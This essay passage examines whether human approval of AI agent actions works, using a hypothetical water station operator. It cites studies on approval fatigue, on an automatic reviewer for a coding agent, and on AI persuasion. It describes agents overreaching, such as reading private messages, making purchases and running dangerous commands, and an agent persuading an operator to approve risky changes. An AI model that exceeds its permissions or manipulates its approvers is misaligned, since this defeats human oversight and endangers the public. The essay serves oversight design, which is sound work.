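The first three results come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned work, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

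Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%). Some of these approvals were not clearly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Excluding that request, the approval rate was about 32%. These participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

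Setting rules beforehand did not help, mainly because people put off most of the decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the requests that went beyond the task. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, if a station gave Lee an "ask me" option for every pressure, Lee might choose it for nearly all of them.

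The two coding results come from a test of auto mode, in which an AI reviewer decides on the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the software site Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer caught 937. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they may give one large decision more thought than many small ones.

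Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they miss, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 1% were dangerous, users who refused 3% could be catching every one. The share of dangerous requests caught is much more informative, although Anthropic ran the test itself and also makes the automatic reviewer.

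If the coding results carried over to the station, human approval would lose an average of about £369 per request, while the automatic reviewer would gain about £385. They may not, because Lee knows the station and would see far fewer requests than the testers did. But the results complicate the case against agents as approvers, because a second agent may be a weaker check than an attentive second person and still be better than a tired one.

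Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this tiredness approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough to judge the action. One prompt showed a short command that looked routine but could run any code hidden in a script.

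A request at the station should show the current pressure, the requested pressure, how close that is to the 6.5 bar trip point, and the age of the main. It shouldn't read "write 500 to register 12", even if the gateway will send exactly that. Lee also needs to know whether anyone can reverse the change, which Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make clearer.

A normal-looking display can also discourage people from checking. In the formative study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether an AI system's work needed further evaluation by looking at whether it appeared to function. A visible failure could prompt them to start actively checking again. At the station, the pressure graph may look perfect at 5.0 bar until the main bursts, so Lee needs to check the condition of the pipe as well as the graph.

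### When the agent argues for its request

The agent usually writes the explanation that Lee reads, and it may be very good at making that explanation persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford (Hackenburg et al., 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

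The study doesn't show how often an AI agent could persuade an operator to approve a dangerous command. Lee can check a claim about open hydrants against a flow meter or phone the fire service, and has professional reasons to do so. Donating to a cause is also a different kind of decision from changing the pressure in a water main. But Lee may have only a minute to decide, and may have come to trust the agent after months of good advice.

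The risk is serious enough to limit what the agent can put on the approval screen. The agent could choose a reason from a fixed list, such as "high demand" or "firefighting", and the gateway could add readings directly from the sensors. Lee would lose some useful explanation when the agent had noticed something unusual, so a second page could show the agent's own text, marked as unverified, for Lee to read after the measurements.

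### The dispute over constant approval

MeriTalk (2026) reported that US officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 disagreed about how much human approval is practical. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to give AI tools narrow permissions, monitor them continuously, and let them work and report back.

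Phogat's case for human approval is strong when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. A person may know something that the agent's data doesn't include, and a named approver gives investigators someone to question afterwards. People are also less likely than a second agent to be fooled by the same planted text. An agency that removes human approval to save money may learn only after an accident which mistakes its staff had been catching.

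Rojas's concern is just as reasonable, and the fatigue results support it. The pumping agent can send a command every 10 minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. If Lee had to approve all of them, the last would arrive at about the point where Anthropic's testers were catching only 5% of dangerous commands. Lee would spend most of the shift's attention on 0.2 bar changes between 3.5 and 4.5 bar, where mistakes do little harm.

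The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "in the loop" can mean approving every command or supervising the work as a whole. Rojas didn't want agents to act without restriction, and said he would not give one his own privileges. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security supplier, said at the same event that staff responsible for an agent need a way to stop it. Under that arrangement, Lee could supervise all evening but approve only the few requests above 4.5 bar.

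This compromise works only if Lee judges those few requests well, which the owner can test. With the operators' knowledge, the gateway could occasionally show a deliberately wrong request that it would never carry out. If Lee caught nine out of ten, the owner could be reasonably confident that Lee's true catch rate was above the 50% that the station needs. Eight out of ten would fall just short of 95% confidence. If Lee approved most of the wrong requests, the owner should stop treating approval as a safeguard for 5.0 bar and let only the reviewed procedure set that pressure.
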